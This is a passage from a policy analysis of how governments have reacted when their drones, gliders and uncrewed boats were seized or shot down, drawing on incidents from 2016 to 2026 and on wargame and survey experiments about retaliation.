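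Sutton suspects that something of this kind happened in Indonesia, and finds it hard to believe that the military couldn't identify the Selayar glider when it had three nearly identical ones to compare it with. A more charitable reading is that the navy may not have known who used the glider. The analyst Connie Rahakundini Bakrie warned Indonesians at the time that it might not have been the country that made it. But the navy could still have said that the glider was a Sea Wing, built in China, without saying who operated it, as the Philippine navy more or less did four years later.

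A government that says nothing in public can still confront the culprit in private. It can show an ambassador the serial numbers and ask for the behaviour to stop, which spares both sides a public quarrel. It can also hint at its own capabilities. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, model a defender that cannot reliably trace attacks but can signal its power to retaliate, and find that even noisy signals sometimes deter. A culprit that hears nothing cannot know it has been identified and has no new reason to stop sending gliders.

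## How have states reacted when their uncrewed craft were seized or shot down?

In nearly all the well-documented seizures and shootdowns of uncrewed craft, the attacker was in plain view or announced what it had done, so identifying it required no forensic inquiry. The cases are therefore useful evidence about how the absence of a crew affects states' reactions, but weak evidence about deniability. They bear most directly on remote-controlled restraint, Lin-Greenberg's thesis that states retaliate less over lost drones than over lost crewed craft.

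### A glider off Subic Bay, 2016

On 15 December 2016 the USNS Bowditch, an American survey ship, was collecting two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese navy rescue ship that had been following it lowered a small boat and took one of them. The Bowditch's crew radioed to ask for the glider back. The Chinese ship acknowledged the call and sailed away.

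The seizure took place in the Philippine exclusive economic zone, where China had no recognised right to police. The United States said the glider was government property and had been collecting ocean data lawfully. China said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships. That is hard to believe, because the owner was nearby and asking for it back.

The glider cost about $150,000 and collected unclassified data such as temperature and salinity. The Bowditch could not have stopped a Chinese naval vessel, and sending a warship to do so would have put sailors at risk for a commercially available instrument. The Obama administration lodged a formal protest and demanded the glider's return. Donald Trump, then president-elect, accused China of stealing it and later suggested letting China keep it. On 20 December China handed it to an American destroyer near the place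 of the seizure, while complaining that Washington had hyped up the incident. China had five days to examine the glider and faced no visible penalty.

Chinese vessels had been harassing the Bowditch itself for years. A frigate forced it to leave part of the Yellow Sea in March 2001, patrol boats and aircraft did the same in 2002, and a fishing boat bumped and damaged it in 2003. None of them seized the ship, which carries about fifty people, whereas China could seize the glider without detaining anyone.

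### A surveillance drone near Hormuz, 2019

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4, a surveillance drone with a wider wingspan than many airliners. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace. The United States said it was 34 kilometres from the Iranian coast when the missile hit, which would put it well outside the 22-kilometre limit of territorial waters.

Iran shot down the $130 million US drone a week after attacks on two tankers that Washington blamed on Iran. The US military prepared to strike three Iranian sites, but Trump called off the operation. He wrote the next day that he had stopped it ten minutes before it was due to begin, after hearing that about 150 people would die, which he called "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". Lin-Greenberg also quotes him as saying that "we had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference".

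The United States instead carried out a cyberattack that damaged Iran's ability to target tankers, and a few days later it imposed sanctions on Iran's supreme leader. In July, the United States said the USS Boxer, an American assault ship, had brought down an Iranian drone that flew close to it. Iran denied losing a drone, and the matter went no further.

Inkstick Media's *Ladder Theory* concludes that the shootdown did not lead to a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump's words partly support this. He said that no American had died, but also that a retaliatory strike would kill many Iranians, so he might have approved a strike on an unstaffed radar. The case is also weak evidence of a firm rule against escalating over drones, since the American government came within minutes of killing people over the loss of one.

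The presence of a crew seems to have mattered to Iran as well. An Iranian commander said an American patrol plane with about 35 people aboard had been flying near the drone, and that Iran had chosen not to shoot at it.

### Three Saildrones, 2022

A Saildrone is a small uncrewed boat that runs on wind and solar power and carries cameras and radar. On the night of 29 August 2022, a support ship belonging to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular armed forces, attached a line to an American Saildrone in the Persian Gulf and began towing it away. An American patrol ship closed in and a helicopter took off from Bahrain. After about four hours, the Iranians dropped the line and left.

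On 1 September a warship of Iran's regular navy hauled two more Saildrones out of the southern Red Sea. Two American destroyers and their helicopters went to the scene, and the next morning the Iranian crew pushed both boats back into the water while state television filmed. The US Navy said the boats' cameras were missing.

Both governments agreed that the boats were American. The United States said they had been operating lawfully in international waters, while Iran said they were a danger to shipping. The United States could have abandoned them, since by its own account they contained commercial technology and no sensitive data. It sent warships but chose not to fire, and Iran released the boats both times. The response put hundreds of American sailors close to an armed Iranian ship to recover two uncrewed boats. An incident involving uncrewed craft can therefore quickly lead to a confrontation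 between crewed ships.

### A Reaper over the Black Sea, 2023

On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large surveillance and attack drone, over the Black Sea. Washington said the drone was in international airspace. Moscow said it had entered an area Russia had closed to other aircraft because of the war in Ukraine. According to the United States, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it until one of them hit the drone's propeller, and the remote operators had to bring it down in the sea.

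Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control after a sharp manoeuvre. Two days later the Pentagon released video from the drone's camera. It showed a fighter dumping fuel as it approached and, after a break in the picture, a bent propeller blade. The video was harder for Moscow to dispute than a pilot's testimony would have been.

The United States had few ways to recover the wreck. The water was deep, and it had no warships in the Black Sea because Turkey had closed the straits to them. The operators had erased sensitive software remotely. Washington summoned the Russian ambassador, and the two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone. Russia gave its pilots awards. American drone flights resumed within days, but officials told reporters that the drones were keeping further from Crimea, so Russia seems to have gained some of what it wanted without a fight.

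### Losses in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Russian drones repeatedly entered the airspace of NATO countries, which typically tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them without trying to shoot them down, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article about Lin-Greenberg's book *The Remote Revolution*. Russia did not launch a major military reprisal for its lost drones. The absence of crews appears to have made NATO more willing to fire and Russia more willing to accept the losses.

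The largest group of recent losses comes from the war between the United States and Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April, but the United States kept up a blockade and fighting resumed around the Strait of Hormuz. This war goes well beyond grey-zone confrontation, so the cases mainly show how far a drone's owner will go once restraint has broken down.

*Iran Says It Shot Down Another US MQ-1 Drone* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a Washington Post count of 45 Reapers lost since the war began, a quarter of the American fleet. Replacing them could cost up to $2.25 billion. In November the IRGC claimed to have shot down its sixteenth MQ-1, according to *IRGC shoots down 16th US MQ-1 drone over Qeshm Island* (Press TV, 2026), a report from Iranian state media. The United States retired the original MQ-1 in 2018, though a later variant is still in service.

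In September 2026, Iranian state television reported the capture of an American underwater drone, a Dive-LD, at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* described this as a repeat of an earlier effort by Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). An American spokesman said the drone had malfunctioned during a survey. He played down the loss, saying the drone was an older model with no classified sonar or radar.

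A week later, small Iranian boats tried to take a Saildrone. This time American forces opened fire and destroyed two of the boats (Toropin, 2026, *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats*, Associated Press). Iranian state media said the boats were fishing vessels and that several fishermen were missing. The US military had long described the technology on Saildrones as commercially available and not sensitive.

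In 2022, American ships waited for hours while Iranians towed the same type of boat. By 2026 they were willing to use deadly force to keep one. Nobody was aboard in either case, so the war is the obvious explanation for the change. The American forces in September were also stopping a theft in progress, whereas the Dive-LD was already gone, leaving only reprisal or recovery as options.

Iran has been losing uncrewed boats too. On 30 November, Arab News' *US says it destroyed Iranian sea drone attempting to lay mines* (2026) reported that American forces watched the IRGC launch one to lay mines in the strait and destroyed it. Schuler's *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists* (2026) reported another on 4 December. Two days later, in Press TV's *‘Intelligence superiority’* (2026), the IRGC gave details of its seizure of an American Corsair drone boat, which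 it valued at more than $1.5 million.

The seizure might have been a reply in kind, or Iran might simply have seen an opportunity. The claim also needs some caution, because *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV* (Barrett, 2026) reported that an American official had denied in September that an Iranian video showed a Saildrone in flames.

### When people were aboard

The clearest comparison between downing a drone and downing a crewed aircraft comes from Turkey in 2015. In October it shot down a drone that had crossed its border from Syria. Turkish officials said the drone was Russian-made, but Moscow did not acknowledge the drone and took no visible action. On 24 November a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber. Gunmen on the ground killed the pilot as he came down by parachute, and a Russian marine died in the rescue operation.

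Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, moved advanced air-defence missiles there, and restricted trade and tourism with Turkey. Relations began to recover only in June 2016, after President Erdoğan sent a letter of regret. The two incidents were less than six weeks apart, and the same two leaders were in power throughout. But the bomber was far more valuable than the small drone. Russia could also disown the drone, and this is the only pair of incidents in which deniability may explain part of the difference in Russia's response.

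Other crewed cases fit the thesis less well. In April 1969 North Korean fighters shot down an EC-121, an American reconnaissance plane, over the Sea of Japan and killed all 31 people aboard. President Nixon considered bombing North Korea, but the United States was already fighting in Vietnam and risked starting a second war. He sent a large naval force, including aircraft carriers, and resumed reconnaissance flights with fighter escorts. Lin-Greenberg reasonably cites the mobilisation as an example of how deaths raise tension, but Nixon did not attack. Trump, meanwhile, came closer to bombing Iran over a drone than many accounts of states' restraint after drone losses would suggest.

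A state whose crewed aircraft is seized may also have to negotiate for the crew's release. On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. Washington secured their release with a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without permission. China returned the aircraft in pieces that July.

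When sailors or aircrew are captured, their state can be more restrained because it wants them back alive. In January 2016 Iran detained ten American sailors whose two patrol boats had strayed into its waters, and released them the next day. Secretary of State John Kerry thanked Iran for its cooperation. The United States did not have to express regret to recover the Bowditch's uncrewed glider.

The table pairs each uncrewed loss with a similar crewed case.

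| Uncrewed loss | Similar crewed case | Was the response to the crewed case stronger? | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian drone, October 2015 | Russian bomber, November 2015 | Much stronger | Russia could disown the drone, and the bomber was worth far more |
| Bowditch's glider, 2016 | EP-3, 2001 | No, Washington expressed regret | A Chinese pilot had died, and China held the American crew |
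| RQ-4, 2019 | EC-121, 1969 | A larger mobilisation, but no attack in either case | The United States was already at war in Vietnam |
| Saildrones, 2022 | American patrol boats, January 2016 | No | The patrol boats had strayed into Iranian waters, days before a nuclear deal took effect |
| MQ-9, 2023 | British RC-135, September 2022 | Slightly, since Britain added fighter escorts | The Russian missile did not hit |

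In the last crewed case, a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance aircraft carrying up to thirty people over the Black Sea. Britain publicly accepted Russia's explanation that the cause was a technical malfunction. The case shows only how Britain responded when a crew was put in danger, and it might have reacted very differently if the missile had hit and people had died.

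### Why the missing crew may not explain the difference

The reaction to the crewed loss was much stronger in only one of the five pairs. But the pairs are only roughly comparable, and some comparisons within a single presidency fit the thesis better. Six months after Trump called off the retaliatory strike over the RQ-4, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia and killed about 25 of its fighters in air strikes. After protesters attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, Trump ordered the killing of Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general.

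In June 2026 American forces struck Iran again after the downing of an Army Apache, a helicopter that normally carries two people. *Iran live updates* (Brennan, 2026) quotes Trump as saying, "I think it's very important to respond." Press TV's *IRGC downs MQ-9 near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that Iran also claimed to have destroyed a Reaper drone around the same time. By then the two sides were already exchanging fire, so nobody can separate the American response to the drone from the rest of the fighting.

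Lin-Greenberg responds to the objection that governments send drones on less important missions by noting that states also use them against major rivals and over important issues. China watches disputed waters with them, for example, and the United States has sent them to the Baltic states. The RQ-4 and the Black Sea Reaper fit this reply, as both were watching places where a war was under way or seemed possible. The glider and the Saildrones, however, were doing more routine work. A mission in an important location can also be a minor one, and a government may keep crewed aircraft for the flights it most needs to complete.

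The attacker's choice of target is a bigger problem for the comparison. Iran says it spared the patrol plane and shot the drone. China seized a glider but not the Bowditch, and NATO fired on drones but not on jets. Attackers presumably hit drones mainly when they expect a mild response, and they are likely to shoot at a crewed aircraft only in a grave confrontation or by mistake. Both tendencies would make the difference between responses to crewed and uncrewed losses look larger than it would if attackers chose their targets at random.

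Sometimes the state that lost a drone and the state that seized or shot it down both keep the incident quiet. This is harder with a crewed aircraft, because families and colleagues know that people are missing. The public record therefore probably leaves out many of the mildest responses to lost drones.

Even without these biases, four main cases would be too few to measure how often states retaliate. If a government had an even chance of responding with deadly force each time it lost a drone, four non-lethal responses in a row would still happen one time in sixteen (0.5⁴). If the chance were one in four, they would happen almost a third of the time (0.75⁴). The cases suggest that deadly retaliation isn't the normal response, but they don't show whether it is rare or fairly common.

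The United States owned the craft in all four cases. It has a large drone fleet and many ways to respond short of bombing, so its behaviour may be a poor guide to how Vietnam or the Philippines would react. None of the cases involved an uncrewed craft injuring another country's sailors.

These cases show that a state can publicly lose a drone to a known attacker without the incident leading to war. The cost of the craft did not determine the outcome. The United States sent warships to recover cheap Saildrones but called off a planned strike in response to the loss of an RQ-4 worth $130 million. Whether the owner could still recover the craft may have mattered more than its price.

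### Did mild responses invite more seizures?

If states learn that seizing drones is safe, they will probably do it more often. According to MIT News, *The Remote Revolution* describes a related problem, "moral hazard", in which leaders who expect to lose less by using drones may enter more confrontations.

Iran's record is the most suggestive. It captured an American stealth drone in 2011 and refused to return it when President Obama asked. In 2012 Iranian jets fired at an American Predator over the Gulf and missed. Iran shot down the RQ-4 in 2019 and seized the Saildrones in 2022, and the many losses of 2026 came later. But relations worsened for other reasons, including the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018. Iran also detained American sailors in the same period, so it was not targeting only drones.

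The two Saildrone incidents of 2022 were only days apart, even though American ships had forced the Iranians to give up the first boat. Different Iranian services carried them out in different seas, and the second crew might not have been responding to the first encounter. Taking back the drones may have discouraged later attempts, but American patrols and Iranian politics also changed during the same months, so the effect cannot be isolated.

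In July 2023, four months after the collision over the Black Sea, Russian fighters harassed American Reapers over Syria, and a flare damaged one drone's propeller. The mild American response to the collision may have encouraged the pilots. That month a Russian fighter also flew dangerously close to a crewed American surveillance plane over Syria, so Russian pilots had become more aggressive towards crewed aircraft too. China, by contrast, is not publicly known to have followed its 2016 seizure with a series of similar ones.

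The effect of mild responses may also depend on what the attacker wanted. Russia benefited from pushing American drones further from Crimea, even if it never hit another one. China may have wanted only to examine a glider or embarrass Washington. Counting repeat seizures would not capture either kind of success.

Lin-Greenberg expects states to stop tolerating the loss of uncrewed craft if repeated losses seriously weaken their militaries, and expects states with small fleets to reach that point sooner. The United States kept flying Reapers after losing a quarter of them, and the head of its air force called them the "most valuable player" of the bombing campaign, according to DeCamp. A coast guard that depends on a few donated drones to watch a reef could lose them all in a single afternoon, and would then have to either send a crew or leave the reef unwatched.

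## What do wargames and survey experiments show about drones and retaliation?

Real incidents can't isolate the effect of having no crew aboard, so the evidence for remote-controlled restraint comes largely from experiments, most of them Lin-Greenberg's. In these experiments, two groups get the same scenario, except that the lost aircraft is crewed in one version and uncrewed in the other.

The thesis predicts that military planners will retaliate more mildly when enemy fire destroys a drone than when it destroys a crewed aircraft. This is because they will feel less need to damage the attacker's forces or protect their country's reputation for resolve, and because they will be less angry and so less inclined to take risks for revenge.

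### Seven teams and one missile

*Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) describes a wargame held at MIT Lincoln Labs and Harvard in autumn 2017. Lin-Greenberg randomly divided 28 players with military experience into seven teams. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

The scenario involved two invented Central Asian countries. Dakastan, an American ally, is disputing a border region with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

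All three crewed teams recommended a military strike, but none of the four drone teams did. One drone team moved future flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another proposed condemning it at the United Nations, threatened sanctions and planned fighter escorts for later drones. A third chose a diplomatic protest, a higher state of alert and another reconnaissance flight, and the fourth planned a show of force near the border.

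The crewed teams' plans varied more than the headline result suggests. Two planned to hit Katunian military sites to weaken the country's forces. The third planned to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies, striking only forces that got in their way.

Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that seven games are too few for proper statistics, but a simple count gives some idea of how likely the split was to arise by chance. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that exactly those three would get the crewed version was one in 35, because there are 35 ways to choose three teams from seven. If we count only the two teams that planned strikes as retaliation, the chance that both would get the crewed version rises to one in seven.

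The two aircraft differed in value as well as crewing. An MC-12 cost $17 million and a Predator just over $4 million, and the Predator was close to retirement. One player joked that Katunia was helping the Americans get rid of old drones. Another said that losing an extremely sensitive aircraft could justify sending in special forces or bombing the wreckage. A team that had lost a new and secret drone might have been less relaxed.

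### What the players worried about

The players' emotions differed roughly as the thesis predicts. Members of the drone teams made jokes, such as "Where do you bury the survivors?" On a crewed team, an army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Lin-Greenberg found a desire to punish Katunia on two of the three crewed teams and on none of the drone teams. Several players also treated recovering the bodies as an obligation, even though it meant sending troops into another country.

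Players mostly discussed the more practical questions of what would prevent another attack and how Katunia would react, which Lin-Greenberg calls instrumental reasons. The drone teams thought a strike would probably kill Katunians and provoke a counter-attack, and the loss of a Predator did not seem to justify that risk. One of them had agreed to destroy the missile site before changing its mind. The crewed teams saw the same danger but were willing to accept more risk. One chose to bomb aircraft hangars because this was less likely to kill anyone, and another overruled a member who wanted to move forces into position first and strike only if Katunia did not back down.

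The drone teams' concern about looking weak fits the thesis less well. Lin-Greenberg expected them to say little about it, but three of the four raised it, compared with two of the three crewed teams. Players said that doing nothing would hand Katunia a win or encourage further attacks, perhaps on crewed aircraft. They looked for ways to show strength without using force, and one team threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. The game ended before anyone could test that threat. Incidents at a disputed reef usually recur, so a planner who tolerates the first loss may feel bound to respond to a later one.

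### When the pilot survives

Everyone aboard died in the crewed version of the game, so it can't show whether the players were reacting to the deaths or to an attack on a crewed aircraft. To separate the two, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American military officers and varied the pilot's fate. The officers chose one of five responses, scored from 1 to 5: no action, a formal diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of military force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

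*Remote Controlled Restraint*, a doctoral dissertation (Lin-Greenberg, 2019), gives fuller figures for a smaller sample of 78 officers and for 1,609 members of the American public. Here the crewed aircraft was a U-2 spy plane and the drone was a Global Hawk, the large type that Iran shot down in 2019. The table combines the public's answers about militarily weak and strong rivals.

| What the rival's missile did | Officers, average score | Officers choosing an airstrike | Public, average score | Public choosing an airstrike |
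|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed a drone | 3.1 | 21% | 2.6 | 8% |
| Downed a crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 3.7 | 32% | 3.2 | 16% |
| Downed a crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 3.7 | 26% | 3.4 | 21% |
| Downed a crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 4.2 | 57% | 3.5 | 27% |

(The dissertation prints an average of 3.87 for officers whose pilot was rescued, but the answers it lists work out at 3.68.)

Each group of officers had only about 20 people, so the gap between responses to a lost drone and a surviving pilot could be due to chance. The public sample is large enough to rule out chance. Among the public, that gap was about 70 per cent as large as the gap between a lost drone and a dead pilot. Schelling's idea that a death marks a natural line therefore explains only part of the result. Lin-Greenberg suggests that people see an attack on a crewed aircraft as proof that the attacker is willing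 to kill, and attribute the pilot's survival to luck.

This is probably the most useful finding for the grey zone, where ramming and water cannon rarely kill anyone. If it holds for boats, governments would face more pressure to respond when a crewed patrol boat is rammed than when an uncrewed one is, even if nobody is hurt.

The survey also shows that restraint has limits. Four of the 19 officers who lost a drone wanted an airstrike, an option all four drone teams had rejected. The Global Hawk's much higher value may explain the difference. Discussion may also have moderated the teams, since on at least one, senior members talked a colleague out of a strike.

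### Shooting at someone else's drone

In a second game, the same players were the ones deciding whether to shoot. A Katunian attack aircraft had made low passes over military outposts, was ignoring radio calls and would reach an airbase used by American forces in 30 minutes. Three teams faced a crewed Su-25 jet and four faced a CH-4 attack drone.

The teams facing the jet looked for innocent explanations, such as that the pilot was lost, had a broken radio or wanted to defect. They planned to respond in stages, starting with an escort by fighters, and two of the three teams would then have fired warning shots. The teams facing the drone were quicker to assume an attack and more willing to skip steps. One player called the planned shootdown a "turkey shoot". A fighter pilot also gave a practical reason for the haste, which was that warning shots do little good if nobody is aboard to see them.

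In the matching survey, 51 per cent of officers would have shot down the drone and 10 per cent the jet. Among 303 members of the public, the figures were 36 and 9 per cent. Lin-Greenberg suggests that people expect a rival to be as forgiving about a lost drone as they would be themselves, although no player or respondent put it that way. If this is right, restraint after losing a drone helps make drones attractive targets.

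The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran a similar survey experiment in 2016. Its *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* asked people about a territorial dispute involving their own country or a close ally. Half read about drones throughout and half about crewed aircraft. Both groups said whether they would send aircraft into the disputed territory at a 50 per cent risk of losing them, whether they would shoot down the other side's aircraft, and whether, after losing one of their own, they would shoot down the next military plane the other side sent, crewed or not.

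Among 259 Americans recruited online, support for sending aircraft was about 52 per cent for drones and 42 per cent for crewed planes. Support for shooting down the other side's aircraft was 72 per cent for drones and 45 per cent for crewed planes. After the loss of a drone, 23 per cent wanted to retaliate, compared with 64 per cent after the loss of a crewed plane. A separate group of 656 people who knew more about the subject, almost half of whom had served in the military, gave similar answers about retaliation.

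The ten-point difference in support for sending aircraft is the least certain of these results. CNAS describes the gap in support for shooting down aircraft as much smaller than the gap for sending them, but its own figures don't show this. AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, a trade-press summary of the survey, reported that almost 70 per cent would send drones, perhaps because it described a different sample.

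Other research on whether drones raise support for using force deals mainly with strikes on militants. In a separate 2016 paper, CNAS noted that ordinary opinion polls measure approval of drone strikes without offering an alternative, so they can't show a preference for drones over crewed aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, used survey experiments to make that comparison among Americans and described the effects as "important but nuanced". The militants could do little to the country sending the drones, whereas a coast guard can retaliate. Support also depends on the chance of success. In Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, the public was more willing to send people into danger on a mission that would succeed than to send a drone on one likely to fail.

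CNAS also surveyed 263 people in India, whose answers fit the thesis less well. Like the Americans, they were more willing to send drones than crewed planes, but whether an aircraft had a crew made no statistically significant difference to their support for shooting it down or for retaliating after losing one. They were also much more willing than the Americans to retaliate over the loss of a drone. CNAS suspects that the long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir has made Indians more used to cross-border clashes. People in the Philippines and Vietnam also live with a territorial dispute and might answer more like Indians than Americans.

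### When nobody is sure who did it

In these experiments the players and respondents knew who had fired. For evidence on cases where the attacker is uncertain, we have to turn to research on cyberattacks, which are often hard to trace. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) describes a survey experiment that varied whether an attack was digital or physical, how much harm it did, how certain the attribution was and how long it took. Covertness, meaning uncertain or late attribution, had the largest effect and reduced support for retaliation after both digital and physical attacks. The finding is therefore relevant to cases where an underwater vehicle damages a cable and investigators can't tell for months who sent it.

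Hedgecock and Sukin found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack. But in an experiment described in The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), Leal and Musgrave found that people wanted harsher retaliation for cyberattacks that did more harm, and the harshest for those that killed many people. Respondents treated billions of dollars of economic damage much like several deaths. If Leal and Musgrave are right, a coercer can't count on a mild response just because its craft killed nobody, since cutting a major power cable might provoke more anger than injuring a sailor.

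Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) argue that deniable attacks make retaliation more likely but less intense. This appears to reverse the 2023 finding, but the two are compatible if doubt about the culprit mainly reduces support for harsh responses. A coercer could still benefit from deniability. In the decision rule for coercers set out earlier, suppose the chance of a response rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the harm it does to the coercer falls from 20 to 12. The expected harm once the target has identified the coercer then falls from 10 to 7.2.

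The cyber studies did not vary whether a crew was at risk, and the drone studies did not vary how certain the attribution was, so we don't know whether the two effects add up. A government that has lost an uncrewed boat to an unknown attacker might do even less than either set of studies suggests. Or it might already be so reluctant to respond over an uncrewed boat that doubt about the culprit makes no further difference.

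### From aircraft to boats

The main finding about lost drones probably applies at sea too, because losing an uncrewed boat also leaves no grieving families. But towing a boat away can take hours, which may give its owner time to intervene, whereas a missile destroys an aircraft in seconds. The planners in the wargame were dealing only with wreckage in hostile territory, and most were content to leave it there or ask for it back. In 2022, American commanders sent warships when they could still save their Saildrones.

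The second game may be more relevant to coercion, because the drone was the intruder. Coast guards usually make radio calls and give warnings on the assumption that someone on the other vessel is listening. If sailors behave as the players did, they will give an uncrewed boat less benefit of the doubt than a trawler and fire on it sooner. A remote operator watching through the boat's cameras could still respond to a warning, but the sailors would have to know that someone was watching.

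The same problem arose in an earlier CNAS wargame. CNAS's *Game of Drones*, which shares its title with Lin-Greenberg's article, reports on two days of play at the National Defense University in Washington in October 2015. Unlike Lin-Greenberg's games, the wargame had opposing sides, and four teams played twelve scenarios of up to four moves each. Teams tried to escort intruding drones out of their territory but often failed because they did not know how to reach the operator. They shot drones down without hesitation.

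The players also used drones in ways that an opponent could not easily attribute to them. They flew drones secretly over rivals' territory, and in one scenario a team used them to join a grey-zone conflict it had little political will to enter. Even if a drone's owner was identified, it could claim to have lost the radio link and deny responsibility for what the drone did next. CNAS concluded that drones lower the risk of each operation but make states more likely to get into conflicts.

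In a maritime dispute, however, one team preferred a crewed patrol aircraft because it thought an opponent who acted against one would more clearly look like the aggressor. Other players thought that sending a drone signalled hesitation, which is close to Dunley's view of uncrewed ships. CNAS had no comparison group playing the same scenarios without drones, so its game is better evidence of what people might try than of how much difference drones make.

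Experiments on uncrewed vessels are hard to find. In 2019, Lin-Greenberg proposed a related wargame that would vary whether Chinese warships or coast guard ships act aggressively towards the US Navy. The design could easily include militia trawlers and uncrewed boats. To be useful for the South China Sea, it would also need to vary how sure players are about who is responsible and run for several rounds. The players would preferably include Filipino or Vietnamese officers.

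Like the main seizures and shootdowns, these experiments mostly show how Americans react. In Lin-Greenberg's public survey, people wanted slightly milder responses when the rival was militarily strong. Manila faces a far stronger neighbour and already answers attacks on its crewed boats mostly with protests, so it has little room to respond more mildly to attacks on uncrewed ones. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) notes that existing experiments on autonomous weapons also rely almost entirely on American respondents and often use terrorists as the targets, which may inflate approval.

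### More incidents, milder responses

Lin-Greenberg's book *The Remote Revolution* adds historical evidence from American and Israeli drone operations to the games and surveys. It gives two further reasons to expect less escalation. Drones can gather intelligence that heads off a crisis, and a drone attack offends the target's honour less than an attack by a crewed aircraft. Schleusener's *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons* quotes the book's summary of the overall effect, "more but milder conflicts".

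The publisher's description of *The Remote Revolution* (2025) says its findings "conclusively prove" that drones are far less destabilising than commonly argued. The book's own claims are weaker. According to MIT News, it calls its predictions "probabilistic rather than deterministic" and says drones do not prevent war. Lin-Greenberg also regards the effect of greater autonomy as an open question.

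We can use the surveys to estimate roughly whether milder responses would outweigh a larger number of incidents. The table shows the share of people who would shoot down a rival's aircraft multiplied by the share who would respond with force if they lost one of their own. For losses of crewed aircraft, the rows from Lin-Greenberg's surveys use the version in which the pilot dies.

| Sample | Would shoot (drone / crewed) | Would respond with force (drone / crewed) | Both (drone / crewed) |
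|---|---|---|---|
| Lin-Greenberg, US officers | 51% / 10% | 21% / 57% | 11% / 6% |
| Lin-Greenberg, US public | 36% / 9% | 8% / 27% | 2.9% / 2.5% |
| CNAS, US public | 72% / 45% | 23% / 64% | 17% / 29% |

Survey answers aren't probabilities of war, and the questions differed, so the levels in the last column mean little. The ratios are more informative. In all three samples, people were roughly three times as likely to want a forceful response to the loss of a crewed craft as to the loss of a drone. That consistency is good evidence for remote-controlled restraint among Americans who know who the attacker is.

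But the readiness to shoot varied much more. The officers were five times as willing to shoot down a drone as a jet, which more than cancels out the restraint. CNAS's American respondents were only 1.6 times as willing, so drones were still safer overall in that sample, even after counting that respondents were about 1.2 times as willing to send them in the first place. Whether drones reduce escalation in total, and not just after each loss, therefore depends on a ratio that differs widely between the experiments. "Conclusively" is too strong, especially when the Indian respondents showed no clear restraint over drones that could offset a rise in incidents.

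## How have states responded when drones attacked merchant ships and nobody took responsibility?

Since 2019, governments have mostly answered unclaimed drone attacks on merchant ships with protests, patrols and sanctions. Remote-controlled restraint gives no reason to expect such a mild response when a drone endangers a ship's crew, because it concerns states that have lost their own drones. Governments may have been unsure whom to blame, or known the culprit and not wanted to fight it. They may also have seen less need to retaliate because few people died.

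Several governments can usually claim a right to respond. A ship has the nationality of the country that registers it (its flag state), but its owner, crew and cargo often come from elsewhere, and the attack may happen off the coast of yet another country.

### Mines in the Gulf of Oman, 2019

On 12 May 2019 explosions damaged four ships anchored off Fujairah in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Norway told the UN Security Council that divers had probably attached magnetic limpet mines to the hulls. They thought a state was most likely responsible but did not name one. On 13 June explosions crippled two tankers in the Gulf of Oman, the Norwegian-owned Front Altair and the Japanese-owned Kokuka Courageous. Both crews abandoned ship, and nobody died.

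The United States blamed Iran within hours of the attack on the tanker Kokuka Courageous. Its main evidence was a video of men in a small boat removing an object from the ship's hull. American officers said the boat belonged to the IRGC and the object was a mine that had failed to explode. But the president of the company operating the tanker said its crew had seen something flying towards the ship, and he doubted that a mine was to blame. Britain accepted the American account, Germany said the video was not enough, Japan asked for more evidence, and Iran denied involvement.

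The United States sent about 1,000 more troops to the region and set up a naval coalition to watch over shipping. It also launched a cyberattack on Iran's ability to target tankers a week after the tanker attacks, but Iran had shot down the American RQ-4 drone by then, so the tanker attacks alone can't explain it. Japan sent a destroyer and patrol aircraft, but kept them out of the coalition and away from the Strait of Hormuz. The United Arab Emirates still declined to name Iran as the attacker, and in July sent coast guard officials to Tehran for talks.

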